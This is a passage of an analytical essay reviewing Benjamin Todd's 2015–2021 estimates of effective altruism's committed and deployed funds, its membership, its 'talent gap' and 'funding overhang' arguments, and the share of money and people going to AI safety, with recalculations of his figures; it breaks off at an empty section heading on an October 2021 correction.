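# Benjamin Todd's estimates of the money and people in effective altruism, and the share going to AI safety

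## Why Todd began counting money and people, 2015 to 2020

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Its members spend much of their effort comparing cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, farm animal welfare or risks from artificial intelligence. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, and was its chief executive in these years. In 2021 he published two rough estimates, one of how much money and how many people the movement had, and one of how they were divided among causes.

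The question mattered to Todd because the answer affected what advice 80,000 Hours should give. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the organisation exists to get talented people working on the most pressing problems, through research, online articles and one-to-one advice. If those problems mostly lack money, it should often recommend "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. If they mostly lack people, it should recommend working on them directly. Todd had faced this choice himself. In a 2017 talk, *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, he said that he and a colleague called Matt had both considered working at 80,000 Hours. Matt could earn more, so he went off to earn and became one of its largest early donors, while Todd ran the organisation.

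### Where the money came from, and how to count it

Two institutions handled most of the money. Open Philanthropy researches causes and recommends grants. Most of the money for these grants comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who have a foundation called Good Ventures. GiveWell evaluates charities, mainly in global health, and many smaller donors follow its recommendations. Open Philanthropy also gives to charities that GiveWell recommends, so Todd left Open Philanthropy's gifts out of GiveWell's figure to avoid counting them twice.

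Much of the later argument depends on the difference between committed and deployed funds. Todd's "committed funds" are a stock, the present value of wealth that donors intend to give to EA causes, most of which they have not yet given. "Deployed funds" are the flow of grants and donations in a single year. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd preferred committed funds as a measure of growth, because they determine how much the movement can eventually spend, and donors may have good reasons to wait. In 2015, for example, Open Philanthropy was granting around $30 million a year, less than half of one percent of Moskovitz's fortune of about $8 billion.

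People are harder to count because effective altruism has no membership register. Todd relied on the EA Survey, a questionnaire open to anyone, which in 2019 asked respondents to rate their own engagement from 1 to 5. A 5 meant heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an EA organisation. A 4 meant extensive contact, such as attending a conference or applying for career coaching, and a 3 meant activities such as subscribing to a podcast or going to regular local events. Researchers call those who answer 4 or 5 "highly engaged" and those who answer 3, 4 or 5 "active".

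### The talent-gap argument of 2015

Money was short in the movement's first years. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), a podcast conversation with his colleague Arden Koehler, Todd recalled that staff at 80,000 Hours started on about £15,000 a year, so an extra $100,000 could have paid four of them.

By November 2015 he thought the position had reversed. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, he argued that the movement was still looking for places to send money when many of its causes needed people more. He called a cause constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. He also defined this for economists in terms of elasticities, with output responding much more strongly to the talent than to the money needed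 to hire it at market rates.

Todd argued that paying more was a slow and inefficient way to get the right people. Training takes years, and donors struggle to judge, day to day, whether a researcher who does not share their aims is making useful progress, so hiring outside a small trusted circle is risky. These problems do not apply to malaria nets or cash transfers, where donors can check the results, and Todd accepted that anyone who thought cash transfers were the best option should regard funding as the main problem. He also made an exception for the campaign against factory farming, whose charities had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to hire them.

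He expected the imbalance to grow for two reasons. First, Open Philanthropy might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. Todd reckoned that a 5% return on that sum would yield $400 million a year and that spreading the capital over 40 years would add $200 million, so the foundation would have to spend well over $400 million a year to use up its money. (The total would be $600 million only in the first year, because the return shrinks as the capital does. A level payment that used up the money in 40 years would be about $466 million a year.) Second, many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and Todd forecast that their donations would rise about tenfold "in the next couple of years". He saw nothing that would soon increase the number of people doing the work to a similar degree.

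The first forecast was reasonably accurate, as Open Philanthropy was granting between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017. The second looks much too high. Todd published no calculation for it, and no series from the following years shows a rise close to tenfold. GiveWell's donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $40 million in 2015 and $80 million in 2019. In 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 22 of the larger earning-to-give donors about their plans, and it updated the answers a year later. The donors' combined giving was $11.1 million, and they expected it to reach $38.7 million in five years.

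AI safety research, which tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, was one of his clearest examples. Two academic centres had raised large grants but might not be able to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but did not think there were enough researchers to fund. Few people were interested in the subject and the skills took years to acquire, so higher salaries would not help much. He also reported that some funders doubted the research could make progress at all and were waiting for someone to show that it could.

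Most of this evidence came from conversations with people Todd knew, and 80,000 Hours had a stake in the conclusion because its work was finding people. He could still have been right, but this was a good reason to ask others.

### Asking the leaders

A survey of 12 organisations in the summer of 2016 had broadly similar results, with animal charities again the exception. The larger survey followed in August 2017 and was conducted mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the results. Todd was not its author, but the acknowledgements thank him for helping to develop the survey.

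Thirty-eight people took part. On a scale from 0 to 4, the organisations rated themselves 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. On average, weighted by organisation size, they thought doubling their funding for three years would let them do 28% more good, and doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. The median respondent would have wanted $1 million in donations to make up for losing a recent senior hire for three years, and $250,000 for a junior one.

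The survey also asked how much good a donation to each of four community-run funds would do. Two of the funds served causes that Todd would later group together. One funded "meta" work, which builds the movement or decides between causes. The other funded longtermist work, on causes that people pursue mainly for their effect on the long-run future. 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in 2018 with 37 leaders, and separately asked 13 people working in global poverty or animal welfare the question about funds. The table gives the median answers, with the EA Community Fund set at 100.

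| | Leaders, 2017 | Leaders, 2018 | Poverty and animal welfare staff, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent constraint (0–4) | 2.5 | 2.8 | – |
| Funding constraint (0–4) | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| EA Community Fund | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 100 | 167 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare Fund | 10 | 10 | 133 |
| Global Development Fund | 5 | 5 | 33 |

The medians are less reliable than they look. In 2017 individual estimates of the funds' relative value ranged over five orders of magnitude. Some respondents skipped questions, and one question got only 15 answers. 80,000 Hours suspected that many respondents had answered hard questions on instinct, and several had answered one of them with 1/x when they meant x. The forum's main topic that year was building the EA community, which will have attracted people who valued such work. GiveWell, one of the largest organisations, gave only one answer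 on the funds. The same person managed both of the top-ranked funds, so respondents may partly have been rating him.

The choice of organisations matters even more for the talent question. The sample left out the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals, charities that can readily use more money to expand their work, while five of the 38 respondents came from Open Philanthropy, which was not short of funds. The ratings are decent evidence about research and movement-building groups, but weak evidence about the charities that received much of the movement's money.

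80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) tested for this kind of bias. Giving each organisation one vote made little difference to the results. The answers from poverty and animal welfare staff differed a good deal, as the last column shows, but even they put the Long-Term Future Fund well above the Global Development Fund.

Todd had always defined "talent gap" in terms of a particular type of talent, but he left that qualification out of his headline, and many readers thought any bright graduate was in demand. In April 2019 80,000 Hours put a notice on the 2015 article and on both surveys, saying that the term had caused confusion and that it was more useful to name the specific skills in short supply for each problem. Todd also wrote a clarification listing nine misconceptions. In his 2020 conversation with Koehler he suggested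 dropping the term "talent constraint" altogether. He gave the example of a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs. The foundation gave trials to about 12 and hired five. He took this to mean that it had enough able and willing people, but too few who could do its research with little training.

### Was the movement growing?

Peter Hurford and Joey Savoie were also trying to measure the movement's growth. The EA Survey had drawn 2,532 participants in 2015 but only 1,837 in 2017, so in *Is EA Growing?* they gathered every indicator they could find. Sign-ups to the EA newsletter had risen from 11,167 to 35,554 in a year, and views of the Wikipedia article on effective altruism from 70,500 to 77,800. Posts in the main Facebook group had halved, though moderators had also become stricter. They concluded that the movement seemed to be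 growing somewhat, perhaps linearly, but that two or three data points per series were too few to be sure.

Hurford's follow-up for 2018 found that fewer people were looking up effective altruism on Google or Wikipedia, while most measures of donations and career changes had reached their highest point in 2017 or 2018. This drop in lookups was partly deliberate, since several organisations had stopped seeking publicity so they could work more closely with people already interested. But growth in the measures of impact was also slowing, and Hurford warned that fewer newcomers could mean less impact some years later.

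One commenter on the 2017 figures pointed out that a long table of indicators gives every row the same weight. Open Philanthropy had raised its giving from $30 million to over $120 million in a year, and that one change probably mattered more than all the page views combined. Todd made the same case in 2021, writing that most growth comes from one or two big sources, so many indicators can stagnate while total resources soar. He therefore preferred a single estimate of the total, even if it was rough.

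### Leaders and the core

Judging whether a cause has too much or too little also requires a view of the right amount. The most convenient source was the Leaders Forum, where organisers surveyed the invitees again in 2019. Critics objected that the invitees did not represent the movement. In the discussion of the *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*, a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the event, conceded that it "did skew longtermist".

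Todd replied on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in May 2020. He compared the leaders' ideal division of resources with the causes that respondents to the 2019 EA Survey ranked first. The leaders wanted 54% for longtermist causes, 20% for meta work and 24% for near-term causes. Among survey respondents who rated their engagement at 5, the shares were 48%, 28% and 24%. Including those who answered 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%. The results differed markedly only among people who answered 3, where global poverty and climate change led. Todd argued that the divide was therefore between the movement's core and its newer or less involved members, rather than between a few dozen leaders and everyone else. About 450 respondents had answered 5. Assuming that 40% of such people had taken the survey, he estimated that there were around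 1,000 of them in total, and more than 2,000 people at 4 or 5.

The core's answers did match the leaders', but this supports the leaders' judgement less than it first appears to. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can rank AI first but still want most of the money to go elsewhere. Readers also suggested that people unpersuaded by longtermism may have drifted away or come to rate themselves as less engaged, in which case the core agrees with the leaders partly because those who disagreed have left it. Todd granted that this might be a factor, but replied that people leaving over the core's unusual priorities was a different problem, and that the leaders still represented the core's views as it stood.

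### The calculation of early 2020

The May 2020 post also showed which causes the most engaged respondents were working on. Todd noted that a count of money would look different, because global health received so much through GiveWell. He had already made such a count early that year, estimating that the movement was deploying about $420 million a year, roughly 60% of it through Open Philanthropy, 20% through GiveWell and 20% from everyone else. For Open Philanthropy, he averaged the grants from 2017 to 2019, because it often records a multi-year grant entirely in the first year.

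This seems to have been his first attempt to divide the movement's resources by cause. The 2017 talk contains no such estimate. The closest figures in the December 2017 annual review are a guess that the community was worth over $1 billion even without Open Philanthropy, and an expected split of donations, but only for donors who had pledged a share of their income. They were expected to give 60% to global poverty, 30% to long-term and meta charities, and 10% to animal welfare.

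By the time Todd made the calculation, he was less sure of his 2015 thesis. No new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared, and between 2017 and 2019 he had wondered whether the number of people was catching up with the money. The figures went unpublished for more than a year. The yearly total appeared in July 2021, with a new estimate of $46 billion in committed funds. The breakdown by cause followed in August, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Todd made a few adjustments to the breakdown before publishing it, but it describes 2019.

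## July 2021: how much money, how many people, and how fast both were growing

In March 2021 the blog Applied Divinity Studies published *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?*, which started from three charts. The donations that GiveWell directed had jumped in 2015 and then levelled off. Open Philanthropy's grants had peaked in 2017. Google searches for "effective altruism" had peaked the same year and then fallen back to about their 2015 level. The lack of growth was odd because Open Philanthropy and others had spent about five years paying people to expand the movement. The blogger speculated that some people lean towards effective altruism before they hear of it, and that most of them had heard of it by 2015.

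Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Why does Applied Divinity Studies think EA hasn’t grown* that the first two charts showed the same thing. GiveWell's total had levelled off because Open Philanthropy's part of it had, while the money from other donors was still rising. Open Philanthropy mostly gives away one couple's fortune, so its plateau was poor evidence about the size of a movement. Membership of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income, had grown about sevenfold since 2015. The blogger had discounted this because the growth rate was falling, but membership was still rising. Grace thought all this was only mild evidence of growth. In *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, the blogger accepted nearly all of her argument and concluded that the movement was stagnating in some ways but not in others.

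Todd answered by distinguishing stocks from flows. In a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he agreed that search volume, which shows how many people discover the movement each year, was flat. But the totals he cared about, of heavily involved people and of money, can keep rising while the yearly intake stays level. In a comment on the March post, he had guessed that these totals were growing by perhaps 20% a year, but admitted he had no good source. In July he tried to estimate them.

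### The $46.1 billion

When 80,000 Hours published Todd's table, he warned that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head. In the EA Forum version, 80,000 Hours added that he had not checked them with the donors. The table's second line, for FTX, was new since 2015. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had heard the case for earning to give at a student event in 2012 and acted on it.

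| Donors | $ billion | Todd's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's $25 billion (Forbes) |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | Bankman-Fried worth $16.2 billion (Forbes); other founders also intend to give |
| GiveWell donors, excluding Good Ventures | 3.3 | $100 million a year at a 4% discount rate |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly far too low |
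| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion in pledges |
| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, 80% drop-out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

The first two lines make up 85% of the total. Todd assumed that Moskovitz would keep a tenth of his fortune, but apparently made no such allowance for Bankman-Fried, who had said only that he would give away most of his. The FTX line is slightly more than Bankman-Fried's entire estimated wealth. The other founders' money may make up the difference, but Todd gave no figure for it. He also didn't discount the FTX shares for being hard to sell, although he noted that the founders owned most of the company and that trying to sell a large part of it would probably crash the price.

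Forbes's estimates are uncertain too. In a November 2022 message quoted in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, Moskovitz wrote that Bloomberg's figure for his wealth was close, apart from around $3 billion in foundation assets, and that Forbes's was about half of Bloomberg's.

The GiveWell line, $3.3 billion, contains an error. At a 4% discount rate, $100 million a year forever is worth $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion. A value of $3.3 billion would require a 3% rate, or donations that grew by 1% a year. The line for Founders Pledge was also too low. Its members are entrepreneurs who pledge part of what they make from selling their companies, and David Goldberg of Founders Pledge pointed out that these pledges had reached $5.7 billion. On Todd's assumption, that makes the line $1.4 billion, though Todd added that the right share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 50%. With both corrections,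 the total is $45.9 billion.

Todd wrote that the total could easily be off by $10 billion, so neither of these slips matters. FTX was a bigger risk to the estimate. In the same post, Todd warned that its value "could easily fall 80%" in a market crash, or if a competitor displaced it. That would take $13.2 billion off the total, more than his margin of error. By October, when Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth above $20 billion, Todd was telling his audience that the figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

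Todd also counted Moskovitz's whole fortune, but for GiveWell's donors he counted the present value of their yearly giving. Open Philanthropy was giving about $250 million a year, so its line in the table would be about $6 billion if he had valued it the way he valued GiveWell's donors. Counting the fortune is defensible, because Moskovitz and Tuna had said that they wanted to give everything away in their lifetimes. But it means that most of the $46.1 billion depended on a few people keeping their word and on the price of their shares.

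### How fast the money grew

To measure growth, Todd also needed a total for 2015, which he guessed was about $10 billion. His other numbers give the same figure. Moskovitz's $8 billion, less the same tenth, comes to $7.2 billion. Todd thought the smaller sources had grown about 2.5-fold, so their $7.1 billion in 2021 implies $2.8 billion in 2015. FTX did not yet exist, so these two amounts make up the whole total.

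Committed funds had therefore grown 4.6-fold, which Todd gave as 37% a year over five years. The exact rate is 36%, but the period matters more, because 2015 to July 2021 is closer to six years. He estimated that deployed funds rose from $160 million to $420 million, or 21% a year, also over five years. That period is too long, because the $420 million figure is for 2019.

| | 2015 | Latest figure | Todd's yearly growth | Recalculated |
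|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $46.1 billion (July 2021) | 37% | 36% over five years, 29% over six |
| Committed funds without FTX | $10 billion | $29.6 billion (July 2021) | – | 24% over five years, 20% over six |
| Deployed funds | $160 million | $420 million (2019) | 21% | 27% over four years |

These slips matter because Todd concluded that the stock of money had grown faster than the spending. With the dates corrected, the two rates are nearly equal, and without FTX the spending grew faster. The two rates still cover different periods. Todd thought most of the growth in the stock had come in 2020 and 2021, during a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies, and his spending figure stops before that.

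Spending did not grow steadily either. From 2017, Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its grant spending flat for several years while it judged its results and built up its staff. This was the plateau that Applied Divinity Studies had noticed.

Todd published no breakdown of the $160 million for 2015, and the total is hard to reconcile with his other figures. If Open Philanthropy gave $30 million and GiveWell's other donors gave $40 million, everyone else gave $90 million. That is more than the $84 million he credited to them in 2019, even though he believed their giving had more than doubled. The most likely explanation is that the $160 million includes $70.4 million that GiveWell recorded from Open Philanthropy in 2015. Applied Divinity Studies had found this money missing from Open Philanthropy's own records for that year.

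Todd also divided the $420 million by the committed funds and got "just over 1%", though the figure is 0.9%. The median respondent at the 2020 Leaders Forum had thought donors should give away 3% of their capital each year, and Todd took the gap as a reason to give more now and invest less for later giving. His calculation compares 2019 spending with 2021 wealth, and giving had risen in between. GiveWell's other donors gave perhaps $40 million more in 2020, and Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its gifts to GiveWell's charities, to $100 million. But these increases are too small to close the gap. Giving 3% of $46.1 billion would take nearly $1.4 billion a year, or about $890 million without FTX, which is still more than twice what the movement was spending.

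So the movement was giving well below the rate its leaders favoured, though that rate may have been wrong. Todd called the argument fairly weak by itself, since it leaves out how good the available grants are. Forum readers disagreed widely about the right rate. One, whose median date for transformative AI was 2030, argued for 10% or more. Another thought the best rate might be zero, because much better opportunities could appear later. A third replied that some grants are investments, and that the best of them beat the financial markets.

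### How many people

Todd took his headcount from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. The survey counts only the people who fill it in, so the researchers estimated what share of members had taken part, using groups whose size they could find out some other way. In a Slack workspace shared by three organisations, 11 of the 28 people who answered a poll had taken the survey (39%). The EA Forum had 1,522 active accounts, and 613 survey respondents said they were Forum members (40%). Organisers of local groups reported 2,124 regular attendees, and 907 survey respondents belonged to such a group (43%).

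Rethink Priorities settled on a response rate of 40% for people who rated their engagement at 4 or 5. The survey had 926 such respondents, which would imply a total of 926 ÷ 0.4, or 2,315. The rate for those who answered 3 was largely a guess, because less involved people are less likely to see the survey or take it. A 30% rate would imply 2,443 people in that group, and a 10% rate would imply 7,330. The central estimate for all active members was 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

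Using Giving What We Can's members as the comparison group would have doubled that estimate. Only 843 of its 4,400 members had taken the 2018 survey, and a response rate of 19% would imply around 13,000 people. Rethink Priorities rejected this comparison because many people take the pledge and have nothing more to do with the movement. That seems right, but the groups it chose have their own bias. People who answer a poll on Slack are probably also more willing than their colleagues to answer a questionnaire. If so, the true response rate was lower and the movement larger. In a January 2022 comment on the Forum version, *EA Survey 2019 Series* (2020), David Moss, who wrote the analysis, said he thought the range had been too wide and the smaller totals were less likely than the larger ones.

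To estimate growth, Todd compared this result with the same calculation for 2020. The number of highly engaged respondents had barely changed, from 926 to 933, but the estimated response rate had fallen from about 40% to about 35%. He put the resulting growth at 14%. Nearly all of that growth comes from the change in the response rate, which is based on a few rough comparisons. If the rate had stayed at 40%, the highly engaged group would have grown by less than 1%, and if it had fallen to 33%, by 22%. A fall is plausible because both questionnaires were long and people learned this at the start, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

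Todd then applied the 14% to all 6,500 active members, which gave 7,400. The 14% came from a comparison of only the highly engaged members, and Moss thought growth among the others was much less certain. In his summary, Todd estimated growth of 10–20% a year from 2018 to 2020, and faster growth before that. He wrote in the post that there was a reasonable chance membership had not grown in 2020, and in the comments he suggested a range of −5% to 30% for the latest year.

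He also corrected a mistake about who was being counted. He had first taken the figure of about 7,000 to mean people at 4 or 5 on the engagement scale, but it also included everyone at 3. He added the figure for 4 and 5 alone, about 2,600 for 2020, but part of the error seems to remain in the post. It equates an earlier estimate of 20% growth with 900 more people a year at 4 or 5, but an extra 900 would be 39% growth on a base of 2,315.

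Even a perfect survey would measure growth late, because people often take several years to go from hearing about effective altruism to filling in the survey, and longer to rate themselves at 4 or 5. Todd concluded that most methods miss recent recruits and so understate growth. But Moss, in the discussion of the Applied Divinity Studies post, concluded from the same delay that a movement that had recruited heavily until 2015 and then stalled would still show rising engagement for years, as earlier recruits became more involved. Comparing people by the year they joined does not show whether growth was understated or had stalled, because those who lost interest have often stopped taking the survey.

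Todd also estimated how large the group would become if recruitment stayed constant. If each year about 300 people became highly engaged and 3% of the group left, its size would level off at 10,000, since 3% of 10,000 is 300. He thought this would take about 25 years, but starting from 2,300, the group would have reached only about 6,400 by then. The percentage growth rate would fall every year, so a rate of 14% could not last unless recruitment increased.

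### The funding overhang

Todd now returned to his 2015 argument about talent gaps under a new name, "funding overhang", which means having more committed money than the available people and projects can use well. He illustrated it with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". For 2015, he supposed that the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people. Employing 30% of those people at $100,000 each would cost donors $75 million a year. If donors withdrew 2% of the money each year, a rate he thought they could keep up forever, they would have $200 million a year to spend, leaving $125 million after salaries. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the same calculation left $775 million.

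The table repeats the calculation with Todd's own estimates in place of the rounded figures, and then with less money from FTX.

| | Funds | People | Income at 2% | Cost of staff | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Todd's illustration | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021, Todd's illustration | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
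| 2021, his estimates | $46.1 billion | 7,400 | $922 million | $222 million | $700 million |
| 2021, FTX down 80% | $32.9 billion | 7,400 | $658 million | $222 million | $436 million |
| 2021, no FTX | $29.6 billion | 7,400 | $592 million | $222 million | $370 million |

Without FTX, the surplus is about half as large, though still three times that of 2015. Money per person rose from $4 million in 2015 to $6.2 million in 2021, but without FTX it was still $4 million in 2021. Todd's claim that funding had grown faster than the number of people therefore depends on FTX, at least on these numbers. The rest of the movement had tripled in size, and its surplus had grown in proportion. Todd himself wrote that money and people had seemed to be growing at similar rates before the latest FTX deal, which would still make the overhang larger in absolute terms. However, the figure of 2,500 people is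 partly invented. In October he put the highly engaged group at around 1,000 in 2015, and growth from there to 2,600 would mean that money grew slightly faster than people even without FTX.

The 2% withdrawal rate is cautious. Todd noted that donors willing to spend all their capital over 30 years could withdraw 3–4%, which would raise the income by 50–100%. A more serious weakness is that the calculation includes only spending on members' salaries. The movement already spent much of its money on things like malaria prevention, which needs few committed members and could use more funding. Todd accepted that the overhang was less obvious in global health. He also told a reader that Open Philanthropy expected to split its money about equally between longtermist work and global health and wellbeing. A large part of the $775 million therefore already had a use.

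Todd's second method was to estimate the dollar value of people's future work. If each person's work was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and the average career had 20 years left, the work of 7,400 people was worth between $7.4 billion and $74 billion, with a central estimate of about $20 billion. In most economies the skills of the workforce are worth more than the physical capital, but Todd thought the reverse was probably true of effective altruism. Excluding FTX, the comparison is between $20 billion of future work and $29.6 billion of funding. It is unclear which is larger, because the first figure could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

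Todd expected the overhang to last at least another five years. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies fairly likely in the short term, and said it would shift the balance back towards people. But he also thought it more likely than not that another donor with about $20 billion would appear. He cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a 50% chance of a new donor on the scale of Good Ventures within five years. A reader pointed out that the forecasters might be counting Bankman-Fried, who was already in the table.

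## August 2021: how the resources were divided, and the share for AI safety

Todd's July post gave a single figure for the movement's yearly giving. Ten days later, 80,000 Hours published his breakdown of that money by cause and an estimate of where the movement's most involved people worked. He again called the numbers extremely rough and said he would be keen to see more thorough ones.

### Rebuilding the $416 million

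The total was $416 million, which the July post had rounded to $420 million. Todd started from his three-year average of Open Philanthropy's grants, made minor adjustments that he did not list, and added money from the other donors.

| Source of money | $ million a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 260 | Average of grants, 2017–2019 |
| GiveWell's other donors | 80 | GiveWell's figure for 2019 |
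| Donations GiveWell influenced but did not record | 20 | GiveWell's best guess |
| Other longtermist and meta donors | 30 | Rough tally of donors Todd knew of |
| Other animal welfare donors | 23 | Ratio of donations to EA funds |
| Other global health donors | 5 | Guess |
| Other near-term causes | 1 | Guess |
| Total | 419 | |

The $3 million difference from Todd's total is probably rounding. About a fifth of the money rests on guesses.

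Todd based his estimate for animal welfare on the community-run funds. Donors had given about $9 million to the Animal Welfare Fund, and $11.6 million to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Meta Fund together. He assumed the same ratio held for all donors outside Open Philanthropy, which gave him $23 million ($30 million × 9 ÷ 11.6). As a check, he noted that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, said it had influenced about $11 million the previous year, roughly half his figure. The assumption is doubtful, because the medium-sized donors Todd knew of may not divide their money as the funds' users do. But removing the whole $23 million would raise AI's share of the money by only about half a percentage point.

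The choice of which donors to include matters far more. Todd counted only those who gave explicitly in the name of effective altruism. He left out the Gates Foundation, and billions of dollars that others spend on cost-effective health programmes, pandemic prevention and climate change. He called this "a very vague boundary". Adding $1 billion of such spending would cut AI's share from 9.6% to 2.8%. Some of the money he included also came from outside the movement. Moss noted that more than 24,000 people appeared to have donated to GiveWell in 2017, over twice his upper estimate of the movement's size, and he expected that many of them had no involvement in it.

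The AI line came to $40 million. It covers only EA donors, so it excludes any safety research that AI companies or governments funded themselves. A few very large grants had a big effect on it. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which would supply $10 million a year, a quarter of the line. In 2019 the foundation gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the *Timeline of AI safety* describes as focused on AI safety and other security risks. Todd did not say which cause he counted this grant under. If the database recorded it all in 2019, his three-year average would count it as $18 million a year. If he also classed it under another cause, moving it to AI would raise AI's share of funding to 14%.

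### Where the people worked

Todd estimated how people were divided among causes from a 2019 EA Survey question about which causes respondents were working on, using only the answers of those who rated their engagement at 5. Respondents could choose several causes, so he rescaled the results to add up to 100%. AI had the largest share at 18%, and movement building had 15%. Rationality and a mixed group of "other near-term" causes had 12% each, global poverty had 6%, and biosecurity had 4%.

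These percentages measure interest in a cause better than they measure hours of work. If Todd only rescaled the totals, someone who ticked AI and three other causes counted as much towards AI's share as someone who worked only on AI. Rethink Charity, which published the survey series, described the answers as causes that people were "researching/studying/working on", so the 18% includes students. According to Moss, only 202 of the 456 respondents at level 5 said they currently worked at an EA organisation.

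To combine people with money, Todd assumed that a year of someone's work was worth $100,000. He called this a total guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. The table compares his results with the division of resources that leaders wanted in 2020.

| Cause | Funding, $ million | Share of funding | People | Share of people | Funding and work combined | Leaders' ideal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
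| Global health | 185 | 44% | 133 | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Meta, including rationality | 26 | 6% | 885 | 38% | 18% | 23% |
| AI | 40 | 10% | 430 | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 55 | 13% | 221 | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 41 | 10% | 96 | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 11 | 3% | 239 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Near-term US policy | 32 | 8% | 10 | 0% | 5% | – |
| Other near-term causes | 2 | 0% | 235 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
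| Scientific research | 22 | 5% | 20 | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 2 | 0% | 88 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Broad longtermism | – | – | – | – | 1%, included above | 9% |
| Total | 416 | 100% | 2,357 | 100% | 100% | 101% |

AI safety had 10% of the funding, 18% of the highly engaged people and 13% of the two combined. The combined share counts each of the 430 people in AI safety as $100,000, which, added to $40 million of funding, gives $83 million out of $652 million.

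Todd concluded from AI's 10% share of the funding that it was unfair to say AI dominated effective altruism. He was right about both the money and the people, and global health received more than four times as much money as AI. But AI was the most common single cause among the most engaged, so meeting core members would have given a different impression from reading the accounts. Todd also used the funding figures to dismiss fears of a "meta trap", in which a movement spends too much of its effort on itself. Meta work received only 6% of the money, or 8% with the running costs of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. However, it had 38% of the people, so the funding figures alone can't show whether the movement had avoided the trap.

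Global health had 44% of the money and 6% of the people, or about $1.4 million a year for each highly engaged person. The average was $176,000, with AI at $93,000 and meta at $29,000. AI's below-average figure doesn't contradict Todd's long-standing argument that the field was short of people rather than money, because yearly grants don't show how much more donors would have given if they had found more researchers worth funding.

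### What if a year of work is worth more?

The combined table depends heavily on the $100,000 figure. In the comments on the EA Forum version, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, one reader proposed $400,000, guessing that more than 20 people doing direct work could each earn over $10 million a year if they switched to earning to give. Their direct work was presumably worth more than that, so the work of those 20 people should be worth over $200 million a year, nearly as much as Todd had allowed for everyone. Todd agreed that the figure was very uncertain and that a few exceptional people drive the average, but replied that the relevant group was the 7,000 or so most engaged members, whose expected donations might be several times lower than those of people already in direct work. He mostly preferred to look at money and people separately.

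If *p* is the value of a year's work in millions of dollars, AI's combined share is

(40 + 430*p*) ÷ (416 + 2,357*p*).

This is a weighted average of AI's share of the money (9.6%) and its share of the people (18.2%). A higher price gives more weight to the people, but the result always stays between the two shares.

| Value of a year's work | AI | Global health | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (money only) | 9.6% | 44.5% | 6.3% |
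| $10,000 | 10.1% | 42.4% | 7.9% |
| $100,000 (Todd) | 12.7% | 30.4% | 17.6% |
| $400,000 (commenter) | 15.6% | 17.5% | 28.0% |
| $1 million | 16.9% | 11.5% | 32.9% |
| No limit (people only) | 18.2% | 5.6% | 37.5% |
| Leaders' ideal, 2020 | 28% | 9% | 23% |

So whatever dollar value is placed on a year's work, AI's share was at least 9.8 percentage points below the 28% that leaders wanted. Global health's excess over what they wanted depends much more on that value. It is 21 points at $100,000 and under nine at $400,000, and it disappears at about $1.9 million. Meta work had less than leaders wanted if a year's work is valued below about $200,000, and more if it is valued above that.

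The sum of money and work is also doubtful because it counts some resources twice. Grants pay many of these people's salaries, so the same work can appear once as funding and again as labour. Subtracting salaries would mean valuing the labour at a lower price, but AI's share would stay within the same range as long as the reduction was similar across causes.

### The October 2021 correction

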